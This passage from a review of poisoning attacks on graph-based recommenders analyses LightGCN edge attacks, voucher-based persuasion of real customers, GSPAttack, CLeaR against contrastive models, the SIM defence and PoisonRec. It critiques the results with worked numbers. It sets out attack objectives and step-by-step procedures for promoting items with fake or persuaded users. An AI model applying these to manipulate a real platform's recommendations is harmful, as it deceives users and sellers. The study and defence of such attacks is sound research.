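A user with 25 clicks has a budget of 15 edits, and on Gowalla each edit means comparing about 41,000 candidates, or some 615,000 calculations in total. Running the propagation over the whole graph for each calculation would be impractical, so the attack holds the items' embeddings fixed and updates only the user's. One click changes only a few terms in the two-layer weights, so each update takes little computation.

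The comparison is with a gradient method taken from attacks on images. It treats each possible click as a number *x* between 0 and 1, measures how steeply the target's score rises as *x* leaves zero, and picks the steepest. Real clicks go all the way to 1, and LightGCN divides by degrees that the click itself changes. If a user has *d* clicks and an item has *q*, a new click gives the item this weight in the user's first layer:

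$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{(d+x)(q+x)}}$$

For a user with 25 clicks and an item with 100, extrapolating from the slope at zero gives a full click a weight of 0.0200, while the true weight is 0.0195. For the same user and an item with a single click, the estimate is 0.200 and the true weight is 0.139. The gradient therefore overestimates the weight of clicks on obscure items by far more than that of clicks on popular ones.

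The study credits its attack's advantage mainly to exact calculation. Its own results suggest a different explanation, because they include a version of the exact search that maximises the target's score and ignores the rivals, as the gradient method does. These are the average improvements in the target's rank on LightGCN, with full access to the model:

| Method | Last.fm | Gowalla | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
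| Gradient, target's score only | 80.2% | 69.4% | 73.3% |
| Exact search, target's score only | 82.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Exact search, target against its rivals | 88.6% | 84.6% | 83.4% |

Calculating the propagation exactly adds one to three percentage points, while targeting the rank instead of the score adds seven to twelve. Li and colleagues' 2016 attack on matrix factorisation also had the weakness of targeting scores, because it added up predicted ratings that couldn't change anyone's list.

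The study concludes that recommenders are easily compromised, but it tested only recommenders, so it doesn't show whether they are as easy to fool as classifiers. A better rank is also hard to compare with a wrong label. The study counts an attack as successful if it improves the rank by at least 80%. When the attacker had to use a separately trained LightGCN, 65% of attacks succeeded on Last.fm, but only 23% on Gowalla and 22% on Yelp. Each percentage is based on 60 user-item pairs.

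### Choosing which customers to persuade

Wang, Liu and Shen found a way to change genuine users' edges without breaking into their accounts. Their attacker is a seller who persuades a few real customers to click or rate the target item, for instance by sending them vouchers. The attack adds no fake users, so a detector that looks for them would find nothing. The seller has to choose which customers to persuade, and even with seven vouchers there are about 4 × 10²⁷ possible choices among Gowalla's 29,858 users.

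They assume that the attacker has the full graph and the trained LightGCN. The attack tries to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|U'|}\sum_{u\in U'}\Big[\lambda\ln\sigma(\hat{y}_{ut})-(1-\lambda)\sum_{j\in L_u,\;j\neq t}\ln\sigma(\hat{y}_{uj})\Big]$$

The first part rewards a higher score for the target. The second rewards lower scores for the items on the user's current list, *L*ᵤ. The weight λ, set to 0.5, balances the two parts. U′ is the set of users whose recommendations count towards the total.

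The attack then takes a single step:

1. Use the trained model to score the target for every user.
2. Put a user in U′ only if σ(*ŷ*ᵤₜ) is at least 0.95. This is the mask.
3. Treat every user's possible click on the target as a number between 0 and 1, and follow the propagation to find how much a small increase in each would raise the total.
4. Choose the users with the largest positive gradients, as many as the budget allows, and set their clicks to 1.

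The mask limits whose recommendation lists the attacker tries to change, but not who can receive a voucher. The attacker can therefore give one to a customer outside U′ whose click would help change the lists of customers in U′.

The attack performed poorly without the mask and improved as the threshold rose. Wang, Liu and Shen explain that gradients for yes-or-no clicks are noisy, and that the attack succeeds most easily on users who already give the target a high score. The shape of the objective is probably another reason. The slope of ln σ(*ŷ*) is 1 − σ(*ŷ*), which is 0.95 for a user whose σ(*ŷ*ᵤₜ) is 0.05 and only 0.05 for a user at 0.95. Without the mask, the first user therefore has 19 times as much influence on the total as the second, although the second is much closer to being shown the target. The mask removes the users who have the most influence but are the hardest to sway. The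 smooth loss that Fang and colleagues used against random walks in 2018 already concentrated on users near the threshold, so it wouldn't have needed the mask.

The attack also keeps the search manageable by calculating the gradient only for clicks on the target item. For Gowalla, this means 29,858 entries instead of 1.2 billion for all possible user-item pairs, which would take up nearly five gigabytes. Wang, Liu and Shen show, for a one-layer model whose starting embeddings point in almost the same direction, that a user's click on the target always has a larger gradient than the same user's click on any other item. They also observed this in trained models with several layers.

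The shortcut also makes the gradient more reliable. A gradient overestimates the effect of clicks on obscure items, but here every candidate click is on the same item, so the item's contribution to the error is the same for all of them and hardly affects which users rank highest.

Wang, Liu and Shen tested the attack on Gowalla and on Yelp data with 31,667 users. The target items came from the 10th, 30th and 50th percentiles of popularity. Instead of a hit ratio, they count the users who have the target in their top 50, leaving out those whom the attacker persuaded. They compare the attack with giving vouchers to random users and to the users for whom the model scores the target highest. The table shows the average counts with the smaller of their two budgets:

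| Dataset and percentile | Clicks added | Random users, model fixed | Highest-scoring users, model fixed | Masked attack, model fixed | Random users, retrained | Highest-scoring users, retrained | Masked attack, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, 10th | 7 | 0.7 | 9.1 | 41.4 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 23.4 |
| Gowalla, 30th | 5 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 39.1 | 12.4 | 11.3 | 23.3 |
| Gowalla, 50th | 3 | 3.9 | 17.1 | 28.9 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 20.5 |
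| Yelp, 10th | 17 | 0 | 7.4 | 60.6 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 23.1 |
| Yelp, 30th | 13 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 16.7 |
| Yelp, 50th | 8 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 20.7 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 13.0 |

With the model fixed, the masked attack works far better than the others. Seven clicks get an unpopular Gowalla item recommended to 41 other people, and twelve get it recommended to 118. Random clicks achieve almost nothing, and adding more can reduce the number of people reached. For items at Gowalla's 50th percentile, raising the number of random clicks from three to eight cut that number from 3.9 to 1.8. This is probably because an item passes less weight to each user as its degree grows. If an item goes from eight clicks to twenty, the weight it passes to each of its original eight users falls by 37%, and twelve new users with unrelated tastes do little to make up for that.

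Retraining changes the picture. The masked attack loses between 29% and 62% of its reach, while random clicks become much more effective. For the least popular Gowalla items, the masked attack's lead over random users shrinks from 59-fold to less than threefold, and for the items at the 50th percentile it comes down to about six people. A new click can act in a fixed model only as an edge, so it matters a great deal who makes it. Once the platform trains on the click, the target's own starting embedding moves too, and any click contributes to that. (Some of the people in the retrained columns might have seen the target anyway, because the comparison doesn't include a retrained model without added clicks.)

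The fixed and retrained tests may both describe a real platform at different times. A service could run new clicks through its existing model for days before retraining, and the seller would get the larger effect until then. After retraining, the effect is modest. The masked attack gets an unpopular item into 23 users' top 50, while each item would be in about 36 if every item on Gowalla appeared equally often.

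One of the simple rules Wang, Liu and Shen tried was to give vouchers to the most active users, on the theory that frequent buyers have the most influence. It did worse than choosing users at random, reaching only 1.9 people after retraining for the least popular Gowalla items, compared with 8.8. The result fits LightGCN's propagation rule, under which a user with 400 clicks passes on a quarter as much per click as a user with 25.

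A persuaded customer seems to help an attack reach more people than a fake user does. After retraining, each of the seven clicks on Gowalla corresponds to about three people reached. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the RevAdv attack needed 131 fake users to reach 87 more people with LightGCN, or about two-thirds of a person per fake user. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in list length, number of target items and how users were selected. The direction of the difference makes sense, though, because a genuine customer already shares items with people of similar taste, while a fake user has to build those connections and dilutes its own influence with each one.

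The seller needs every user's clicks, the trained model and a way to contact particular customers, and the tests assume that everyone who is asked agrees. A platform is more likely than a seller to have all this. Wang, Liu and Shen also tested the chosen clicks on three other LightGCNs with different numbers of layers and embedding lengths, and the attack still outperformed the other attacks. They call this a black-box test, but the attacker still has the target's data and knows what type of model it uses.

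The comparison leaves out all the attacks that optimise fake users. A good reason for this is that a budget of fake users and a budget of vouchers have no common unit. Wang, Liu and Shen give a weaker reason, which is that the methods of Li, Fang, Tang and their colleagues don't apply to graph recommenders because they target matrix factorisation. However, their introduction lists the attack by Tang and colleagues among the few that might apply, and Xie and colleagues later ran it against LightGCN without difficulty.

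### Generating fake users with a surrogate

Nguyen, Quach and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning GNN-based Recommender Systems with Generative Surrogate-based Attacks*, used only fake users in their attack, which they named GSPAttack. They argue that earlier attacks either ignored the type of recommender or targeted older types, and that this may be why graph recommenders had remained open to attack. Later papers cite this work as GSPAttack, often with the year 2022, as Wang and colleagues do in their 2024 survey.

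They see two difficulties that attackers of ordinary graph networks don't have. The graph contains two kinds of node with different roles, and the embeddings of users and items are entangled. A fake click on a western changes the film's embedding and degree, which both affect everyone who has watched it, so an attacker can't adjust the fake users and then work out the effect on items separately.

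GSPAttack trains a surrogate graph recommender together with a generator of fake users and their clicks. Wang and colleagues describe the objective as the rate at which the system recommends the target item, and the training signal as gradients that flow back through the graph propagation. In attacks of this kind, the attacker trains the surrogate on the genuine and fake clicks, adjusts the fake clicks so that the surrogate recommends the target more often, and repeats. The attacker needs the click data and a suitable surrogate, but not the victim model's parameters.

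In a graph model, those gradients contain information that a dot-product surrogate lacks. They reflect the combined effect of profile length, the popularity of filler items, the number of fake users linked to the same item, and the learned embeddings.

Nguyen and colleagues also require the generator's fake data to preserve the correlations between users and items, so that recommendations of everything except the target stay accurate. This requirement conflicts with the generator's first task, and they admit that it seems counterintuitive for an attack, but they consider it just as important to success. Huang and colleagues built a similar requirement into their attack on NeuMF. Preserving accuracy likely keeps the surrogate useful, because if the fake clicks distorted what it learned about genuine tastes, the attacker would be optimising against a model that no longer resembled the victim.

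Nguyen and colleagues report that GSPAttack outperformed every attack they compared it with on four datasets, kept recommendations accurate and withstood various countermeasures. Awesome RecSys Poisoning's *A Survey of Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures in Recommender Systems*, a list that accompanies a 2024 survey, gives the datasets as Frappe (mobile app use), MovieLens, Amazon phone products and what appears to be Last.fm. It classes GSPAttack as an attack that depends on a particular type of model.

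An outside test was less flattering. The researchers who introduced the CLeaR attack in 2023 also ran GSPAttack and several other attacks on LightGCN, with 1% fake users. These are the hit ratios for the top 50:

| Dataset | Random attack | DLAttack | GSPAttack | Best other earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douban | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |
| Epinions | 0.0042 | 0.0091 | 0.0093 | 0.0091 |
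| MovieLens-1M | 0.0020 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| Yelp | 0.000019 | 0.000016 | 0.000011 | 0.000021 |

(The last column leaves out CLeaR. On Epinions, the best other attack was DLAttack.)

Among the earlier attacks, GSPAttack ranked first only on Epinions, where it beat DLAttack, which Huang and colleagues designed for NeuMF, by 0.0002. On MovieLens-1M it did no better than fake users with random clicks. The Yelp hit ratios are too small to separate the attacks, since even the best corresponds to about one list in 48,000. Researchers introducing a new attack have little reason to tune the old ones carefully, which may have lowered GSPAttack's results. Still, GSPAttack was designed for models like LightGCN, so if following the propagation helped it much, the benefit should have appeared there.

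### Promoting an item to a chosen group

A hit ratio weights all users equally, but a seller mostly cares about likely buyers. Guo, Bai and Deng addressed this in 2023 with AutoAttack, which promotes the target item to a chosen group of users. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025) calls this approach more realistic because it aims to reach people who would be interested in the item, but objects that such attacks still need many fake users.

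Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 500 of whom collect old westerns. An attack that puts a rare western on the recommendation lists of 200 collectors and nobody else has a hit ratio of 0.02. An attack that reaches 4% of all users, regardless of taste, has a hit ratio of 0.04 but reaches only about 20 collectors. The second attack scores higher on hit ratio, the usual measure, though the first is ten times as useful to a seller who wants to reach collectors.

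LightGCN's propagation rule suits this aim because a fake user's total direct influence through a filler item hardly depends on the item's popularity. If 80 of an item's 100 genuine raters belong to the group, about 80% of that influence reaches the group, compared with only 10% for a popular item with 1,000 genuine raters, 100 of them in the group. An attacker targeting a group should therefore choose filler items that the group likes and few others do.

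However, to target a group, the attacker has to know who belongs to it or at least what its members click. Group targeting is also not unique to attacks on graph-based recommenders. UNAttack had already tried to bring fake users close to particular genuine ones, and the influence-function attack on matrix factorisation concentrated on 400 chosen users, though both aimed to raise the overall hit ratio.

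### How much the graph contributes

Seeing the trained model helps an attacker more than refining the search does. When the attack in *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* used a separately trained LightGCN instead of the victim's own parameters, its average improvement in rank fell from 89% to 82% on Last.fm, from 85% to 70% on Gowalla and from 83% to 65% on Yelp. The attacker still knew the data and the algorithm, so different random starting values were enough to cause the loss. On Gowalla and Yelp, this loss was greater than the attack's entire gain from targeting rank.

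Against NGCF, the improvement was 47% on Last.fm, 38% on Gowalla and 33% on Yelp. NGCF propagates embeddings over the same graph but transforms them with learned weights as it does so. Much of what the attack appears to exploit in the graph is therefore specific to how LightGCN uses it.

Knowledge of the parameters also goes out of date. One method in the voucher tests relied entirely on the trained model, giving clicks to the users with the highest scores for the target. It easily beat random choice while that model was in place, but after retraining it did worse than random in five of the six tests and was level in the other. The masked attack started from the same model but still beat random choice after retraining. Its extra information can only come from the graph, because in matrix factorisation a new click changes nobody's score until the next training run, so a fixed model provides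 no gradient for the attack to use. Wang, Liu and Shen therefore have the clearest evidence of a gain from the graph itself. Their attack reached between 5 and 18 more people than random choice, among about 30,000 users.

Attackers who use fake users can get a similar result in other ways. RevAdv designed its fake users on matrix factorisation, calculating more carefully how training would respond to them, and raised LightGCN's hit ratio on Gowalla by two-thirds. A fair test of the graph's value to the attacker would be to run one such optimiser on LightGCN and again on its zero-layer version, with the same objective, data and number of fake users. Each set of fake users would then be added separately to the training data of a new LightGCN. If the set designed on LightGCN did clearly better, the difference would be due to propagation.

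## Graph recommenders trained with contrastive learning

Since 2020, many graph recommenders have kept LightGCN's propagation but added contrastive learning to the training. Contrastive learning pulls two altered views of the same node together and pushes different nodes apart. It makes recommendations more accurate and has given these models a reputation for robustness. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the CLeaR attack in 2023, found that under attack, these models stay as accurate overall but recommend the attacker's items to more people than LightGCN does. Tests from 2026 suggest the opposite on MovieLens, but much of the disagreement comes from which items the researchers chose as targets.

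### Two views of the same node

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Graph Learning for Recommendation*, introduced SGL. In each round of training, SGL makes two altered copies of the user-item graph. It can delete random edges, delete random nodes along with their edges, or delete a different set of edges for every layer. LightGCN's propagation on the two copies gives each node two embeddings, called views. SGL then adds a loss called InfoNCE:

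$$L_{cl}=\sum_i-\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{z}'_i\cdot\mathbf{z}''_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathbf{z}'_i\cdot\mathbf{z}''_j/\tau)}$$

Here **z**′ᵢ and **z**″ᵢ are the two views of node *i*, scaled to length 1 so that their dot product depends only on the angle between them. The sum over *j* covers all nodes of the same type as *i* (users or items), including *i* itself. Training minimizes the BPR loss plus a multiple of the InfoNCE loss.

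The temperature τ, often 0.2, controls which nodes the loss pushes away hardest. Suppose the two views of a western have a dot product of 0.9, and the western's dot products with two other films are 0.5 and 0. Dividing these by 0.2 and exponentiating gives 90, 12 and 1, so the loss is −log(90/103), or 0.14. The more similar film contributes twelve times as much to the denominator as the other. If training reduced that film's dot product to 0 as well, the loss would fall to 0.02.

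SGL's inventors expected the altered graphs to teach the model which patterns survive small changes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Are Graph Augmentations Necessary?*, tested this by leaving the graph unaltered, so that the two views of a node were identical and the loss could only push different nodes apart. Recall in the top 20 hardly changed:

| Model | Yelp | Amazon-Book |
|---|---|---|
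| LightGCN | 0.0639 | 0.0410 |
| SGL with deleted edges | 0.0675 | 0.0478 |
| SGL with an unaltered graph | 0.0671 | 0.0466 |
| SimGCL | 0.0721 | 0.0515 |
| InfoNCE without the BPR loss | 0.0245 | 0.0314 |

Most of the gain from contrastive learning comes from pushing node embeddings apart. Yu and colleagues built SimGCL on this finding. SimGCL leaves the graph unchanged and creates the two views by adding a little random noise to the embeddings at every layer. *XSimGCL* (2022) presents a faster version, which handles recommendation and contrastive learning in a single pass.

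Contrastive learning also changes which items the models recommend. BPR pulls user embeddings towards popular items because those items appear in so many of its training examples, and propagation strengthens the effect. InfoNCE counteracts this. Wu and colleagues found that on Amazon-Book, the most popular 0.83% of items accounted for 40% of LightGCN's recall but only 29% of SGL's. SimGCL's entire improvement over LightGCN came from less popular items, and it did slightly worse on the most popular ones.

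### Accurate overall, but more exposed

The reputation for robustness comes partly from a test in which Wu and colleagues added false clicks amounting to as much as 20% of the training data. SGL lost less accuracy than LightGCN, and on Amazon-Book it was more accurate with 20% false clicks than LightGCN was with none. But Wu and colleagues measured only recall, which may not reveal the promotion of a few items.

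Wang and colleagues measured recall and hit ratio under the random attack for LightGCN, SGL, SimGCL, XSimGCL and SSL4Rec, an older contrastive method that makes its views from item features. On DouBan and Epinions, the contrastive models' recall held steady as the number of fake users grew, but their hit ratios rose above LightGCN's.

Wang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of contrastively trained recommenders to the spread of their embeddings. In LightGCN, users and popular items form clusters, with unpopular items far away. Contrastive training spreads the embeddings out, which brings unpopular items closer to users. An attacker's target item is usually unpopular, so the attack doesn't have to move it as far.

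They describe the spread in terms of singular values, which measure how far a set of embeddings extends in each of several directions at right angles to one another. Four embeddings of length 1 that all point the same way have singular values of 2 and 0. If two of them turn through a right angle, both values become 1.41. A flatter set of singular values means a more even spread, and Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on InfoNCE that seems to favour one:

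$$\frac{L_{cl}}{N}<\log N+s_{\max}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k s_k$$

N is the number of nodes, so the left-hand side is the loss per node. Each *s*ₖ is the product of the *k*-th largest singular values of the two sets of views, and *s*ₘₐₓ is the largest of these products. Wang and colleagues treat minimising InfoNCE as equivalent to minimising this limit, which would shrink the largest singular value.

However, the limit is too loose to support that step. At a temperature of 1, which the proof assumes, InfoNCE can't exceed log N + 2 per node, or about 14 for the 151,768 users and items in the paper's Epinions data. With embeddings of 64 numbers, the limit is never below about 2,400 per node, so the limit can fall a long way without the loss changing.

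The conclusion is still reasonable. The sum of the squared dot products of all pairs of embeddings equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. In the example with four embeddings, that sum is 16 when they all point the same way and 8 after two of them turn. A loss that pushes different nodes apart should therefore flatten the singular values. The measurements are consistent with this, as LightGCN's singular values fell steeply from largest to smallest and those of the contrastive models fell more gradually.

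### The CLeaR attack

If an even spread helps the target, an attacker might gain by making the spread more even. CLeaR combines an objective that does this with a more familiar one for raising the target's rank.

Calculating the singular values at every step would be slow and numerically unstable, so CLeaR uses a shortcut. Z is the table of all embeddings, with one row per node, and **r** is a random vector:

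$$L_D=-\frac{\lVert Z\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2},\qquad \mathbf{v}=Z^{\top}Z\,\mathbf{r}$$

Multiplying **r** by ZᵀZ turns it towards the direction in which the embeddings extend furthest. For example, if Z has singular values of 2 and 1, (1, 1) becomes (4, 1). The fraction measures how much of the embeddings lies along **v**. Because *L*_D has a minus sign, the attacker weakens the dominant direction by maximising it.

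The second objective compares the target *t* with the lowest-scoring item on each user's list, much as the 2021 attack on NeuMF did:

$$L_R=\sum_u\sum_t g\Big(\hat{y}_{ut}-\min_{i\in L_u}\hat{y}_{ui}\Big),\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}x & x\ge 0\\ e^x-1 & x<0\end{cases}$$

The slope of *g* is 1 once the target has overtaken that item, but only 0.05 when the target is three points behind. The formula therefore gives more weight to users who already have the target on their lists, even though the attack is meant to reach new users. The 2021 loss, by contrast, levelled off once the target was safely ahead.

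CLeaR maximises *L*_D + α*L*_R, where α sets the balance, and alternates between training and attacking:

1. Train the recommender on the genuine data and any fake clicks so far.
2. Use the resulting embeddings to calculate the two objectives.
3. Treat each possible fake click as a number between 0 and 1, and adjust these numbers to raise the combined objective.
4. Have each fake user click the target items and, up to the limit on its activity, the other items with the highest numbers.
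5. Return to step 1 until the attack stops improving.

In the main tests the attacker knows the victim model fully. There are ten target items, chosen at random from the least popular 80%, and the attack size is 1%. These are the hit ratios for the top 50:

| Dataset | Attack | LightGCN | SSL4Rec | SGL | SimGCL | XSimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | Random | 0.0010 | 0.0019 | 0.0038 | 0.0058 | 0.0059 |
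| DouBan | CLeaR | 0.0023 | 0.0181 | 0.0101 | 0.0159 | 0.0100 |
| Epinions | Random | 0.0042 | 0.0082 | 0.0151 | 0.0117 | 0.0161 |
| Epinions | CLeaR | 0.0095 | 0.0556 | 0.0415 | 0.0342 | 0.0470 |
| MovieLens-1M | Random | 0.0020 | 0.0038 | 0.0021 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |
| MovieLens-1M | CLeaR | 0.0024 | 0.0046 | 0.0052 | 0.0084 | 0.0050 |
| Yelp | Random | 0.00002 | 0.00016 | 0.00009 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |
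| Yelp | CLeaR | 0.00003 | 0.00026 | 0.00020 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

The random attack gives the cleanest comparison because it does not depend on the model. Under this attack, every contrastive model had a higher hit ratio than LightGCN on every dataset, although the ratios for SGL on MovieLens and XSimGCL on Yelp were only slightly higher. The gaps are wider under CLeaR. On Epinions, the hit ratio for SSL4Rec corresponds to about 4,200 of 75,887 users, compared with about 720 for LightGCN. On DouBan, it corresponds to 51 of 2,831 users for SSL4Rec and 7 for LightGCN.

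An average item on DouBan would have a hit ratio of 0.0014, since each list holds 50 of 36,821 items. CLeaR raises the target items' hit ratio well above that on the contrastive models. On MovieLens and Yelp, the averages are 0.0143 and 0.0013, and no attack in the table raises the targets to those levels.

Spreading out the embeddings seems to have made the fake clicks more effective. It did not put these items on many recommendation lists by itself. Without an attack, the contrastive models' hit ratios were at most 0.0002 on DouBan and 0.0001 on Epinions.

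It is also unclear how attacks that differ only in their filler items could produce such different results on Epinions. Under the rules of the test, a fake user clicks as many items as an average genuine user, which on Epinions is between six and seven. That isn't enough to cover the ten target items, let alone any filler items. The targets also don't stay unpopular. If the 759 fake users clicked only on the ten targets, each target would receive about 500 clicks, while the average item has fewer than seven.

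CLeaR's lead over the eight earlier attacks in the comparison varies with the dataset. On Epinions, it beat the best of them by 2% on LightGCN but by 3% to 44% on the contrastive models. On MovieLens, it was slightly behind the best on LightGCN but ahead by 7% to 39% on the contrastive models. On DouBan and Yelp, its leads on LightGCN (44% and 25%) were similar to those on most of the contrastive models. It also did best on NGCF and on a neural form of matrix factorisation, neither of which uses contrastive learning. CLeaR's fit to contrastive models may therefore explain its lead on some datasets, but part of its advantage extends to models without contrastive learning.

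### What the wider spread adds

Wang and colleagues also ran each objective separately. They compare the results with no attack at all, but the random attack is a fairer baseline because its fake users click the targets too:

| Dataset | Model | Random attack | Spread only | Rank only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | SSL4Rec | 0.0019 | 0.0057 | 0.0136 | 0.0181 |
| DouBan | SGL | 0.0038 | 0.0047 | 0.0051 | 0.0101 |
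| DouBan | SimGCL | 0.0058 | 0.0051 | 0.0076 | 0.0099 |
| DouBan | XSimGCL | 0.0059 | 0.0035 | 0.0064 | 0.0100 |
| Epinions | SSL4Rec | 0.0082 | 0.0158 | 0.0359 | 0.0556 |
| Epinions | SGL | 0.0151 | 0.0168 | 0.0219 | 0.0415 |
| Epinions | SimGCL | 0.0117 | 0.0094 | 0.0303 | 0.0342 |
| Epinions | XSimGCL | 0.0161 | 0.0245 | 0.0301 | 0.0470 |

(For SimGCL on DouBan, the full attack scores 0.0099 here but 0.0159 in the main results.)

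Widening the spread alone does little, and in three of the eight cases it did worse than random filler items. But adding this goal to the rank objective raised the hit ratio by 13% to 98%. This increase is the best evidence that the spread matters, and it fits the idea that a more even spread helps a target only if something else pulls the target towards users.

In another test on DouBan, the attacker knew the data but not the victim's trained parameters, and designed the fake users using a surrogate model. CLeaR kept 82% to 94% of its hit ratio on the five victim models with LightGCN as the surrogate, and 77% to 92% with NGCF. Neither surrogate has a contrastive loss, so an attacker doesn't need to know that the platform uses one.

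### A defence based on singular values

*When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) returns to CLeaR and adds a defence called SIM (Spectral Irregularity Mitigation), which looks for individual items that don't fit the general pattern. A platform could instead weaken the attack by undoing the even spread, but it would then lose the accuracy gained from contrastive training.

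Genuine items share audiences, so a few main directions describe most of their embeddings well. Fake users connect a target item to an unnatural mix of users, so its embedding should fit those directions less well. After each round of training, SIM rebuilds every item's embedding from the main directions alone and measures the error. It flags items whose error exceeds the average by γ standard deviations. In the next round, an extra loss pushes each flagged item away from the users closest to it. SIM doesn't delete flagged items, since many of them may be genuine.

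These are the results for XSimGCL under CLeaR, with recall in brackets:

| Dataset | No defence | GraphRfi | SIM | Flagged items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | 0.0036 (0.147) | 0.0003 (0.145) | 0 (0.149) | 0 (0.129) |
| Epinions | 0.0164 (0.239) | 0.0148 (0.240) | 0.0144 (0.241) | 0 (0.226) |
| Gowalla | 0.0015 (0.188) | 0.0005 (0.190) | 0.0003 (0.194) | 0 (0.175) |

GraphRfi is the 2020 recommender with built-in fraud detection. SIM did better on all three datasets, but on Epinions it removed only an eighth of the attack's effect. Deleting the flagged items reduced the hit ratio to zero on every dataset (last column), so SIM had flagged all ten targets even on Epinions. Its weakness there is in pushing the flagged items away from users. Wang and colleagues suggest that in such sparse data, a stronger push would also break up the few genuine connections.

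The loss of recall in that column suggests that SIM flags many items that aren't attack targets. If the errors followed a bell curve, SIM would flag about 16% of the catalogue at γ = 1, a value used in the sensitivity tests. That is nearly 6,000 items on DouBan. An attacker who knew about SIM could also try to keep the target's error low, but the tests don't include such an attack.

The 2025 results also cast some doubt on the size of the original effect. On DouBan, SSL4Rec's hit ratio under CLeaR was 0.0181 in the earlier paper but is 0.0018 in the later one. SSL4Rec is now the least exposed of four contrastive models instead of the most exposed. The later tests used embeddings twice as long and three layers instead of two. The later paper again reports that contrastive models are more exposed than LightGCN under the random attack, but it doesn't repeat that comparison for CLeaR.

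### Conflicting results on MovieLens

Xie and colleagues, who developed SharpAP to make attacks transfer better between models, also tested LightGCN, SGL and SimGCL. A hit in their tests means that at least one of five targets appears in a user's top 20. They designed CLeaR's fake users on matrix factorisation:

| Dataset | Attack | LightGCN | SGL | SimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | None | 4.17% | 1.71% | 1.52% |
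| MovieLens-1M | CLeaR | 4.84% | 1.98% | 2.17% |
| Gowalla | None | 0.99% | 0.97% | 1.10% |
| Gowalla | CLeaR | 1.74% | 1.72% | 1.38% |
| Amazon-book | None | 0.158% | 0.209% | 0.162% |
| Amazon-book | CLeaR | 0.181% | 0.219% | 0.211% |

On MovieLens, the targets appear less than half as often under the contrastive models as under LightGCN, both before and after the attack. This seems at first to contradict Wang and colleagues.

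The gap before the attack, however, is not evidence that one model is safer than another. Xie and colleagues drew five targets uniformly from the catalogue of 3,232 films. Each user's list contains 20 films, so it has a 3.1% chance of including at least one target. Averaged over all possible draws, every recommender would therefore have a hit ratio of 3.1% without an attack. LightGCN scored above that and the contrastive models below it because of the particular films drawn. The draw may have included a few popular films, which LightGCN tends to favour.

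Xie and colleagues average over ten runs with different random choices, including the choice of targets, but fifty films are still a small sample when a few popular ones fill so many places. Their unattacked SimGCL also has a hit ratio of 1.52% in one MovieLens table and 2.42% in another, a difference larger than the attack's effect on SimGCL.

The increase in each model's hit ratio under attack is more informative than the hit ratio alone, because the comparison removes some chance variation. On MovieLens, the CLeaR attack raised the hit ratio by 0.67 percentage points on LightGCN, 0.27 on SGL and 0.65 on SimGCL. On Gowalla, it raised the ratio by 0.75 points on both LightGCN and SGL but only 0.28 on SimGCL. On Amazon-book, the increase was largest on SimGCL and smallest on SGL. Contrastive training did not consistently help or hinder the attacker.

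The choice of targets explains most of the gap between LightGCN and SGL on MovieLens. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues drew targets from either the most popular 20% of films or the remaining 80%, and the large gap disappeared. For unpopular targets, CLeaR raised the hit ratio from 0.46% to 0.76% on LightGCN and from 0.35% to 0.67% on SGL. For popular targets, it raised the ratio from 8.1% to 10.5% on LightGCN and from 7.4% to 11.2% on SGL. Wang and colleagues had also found little difference between LightGCN and SGL on MovieLens under the random attack, so the two groups disagree less about SGL than their main results suggest.

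The metric probably matters less. When hits are rare, counting users who see at least one of five targets gives about five times the average for a single target, whichever model is attacked, so the choice of metric can't reverse the order of two models. The length of the list might reverse it if contrastive training moves many unpopular items into places 21 to 50, where only Wang and colleagues would count them. Neither group reports results for both lengths.

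Differences between datasets explain some of the remaining variation. Wang and colleagues found that, under the random attack, contrastive models had the smallest disadvantage on MovieLens, by far their densest dataset. But sparsity alone does not put contrastive models at a disadvantage. When Xie and colleagues tested the random attack on Gowalla, which is also sparse, it raised the hit ratio by 0.16 points on LightGCN, 0.02 on SGL and 0.08 on SimGCL. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* reports a larger effect on SGL than on LightGCN, on a larger version of Gowalla with only unpopular targets.

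Another possible reason is how heavily each group weighted the contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 for every model and dataset in their 2023 tests, whereas Yu and colleagues found that SimGCL was most accurate with weights between 0.2 and 2, depending on the data. If the spread of the embeddings exposes the targets, raising the weight while keeping the targets and fake users the same should raise the hit ratio, but neither group varied the weight this way.

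## Attacks that must work on a model the attacker cannot see

An outsider can open accounts on a service and see the recommendations they get, but seldom knows what type of model produces them. The attacker can use those recommendations as feedback to improve the fake users by trial and error, or design the fake users on a surrogate model and hope the attack transfers to the real one. Results for transfer have been mixed so far. On Amazon data, the 2018 attack on random-walk recommenders no longer outperformed other attacks when the target used matrix factorisation, while CLeaR kept most of its effect when designed on a surrogate.

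### Learning from the recommendations

PoisonRec, an attack from 2020, uses reinforcement learning, guided by feedback, to try to make the target item appear in top-K lists as often as possible. According to the 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues, it treats poisoning as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each depends only on the current situation.

Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the recommender. In a common version, the program tries some clicks, observes a reward *r*, and adjusts its own settings in proportion to

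$$(r-\bar{r})\,\nabla\ln\pi$$

where π is the probability with which it chose those clicks and *r̄* is the average reward so far. Suppose it picks a western or a musical as the filler item with equal probability. With the western, the target appears on 12 of the 100 lists that the attacker can check, and with the musical on 4. The average is 8, so the program makes the western more likely and the musical less likely. It never has to know why the western worked.

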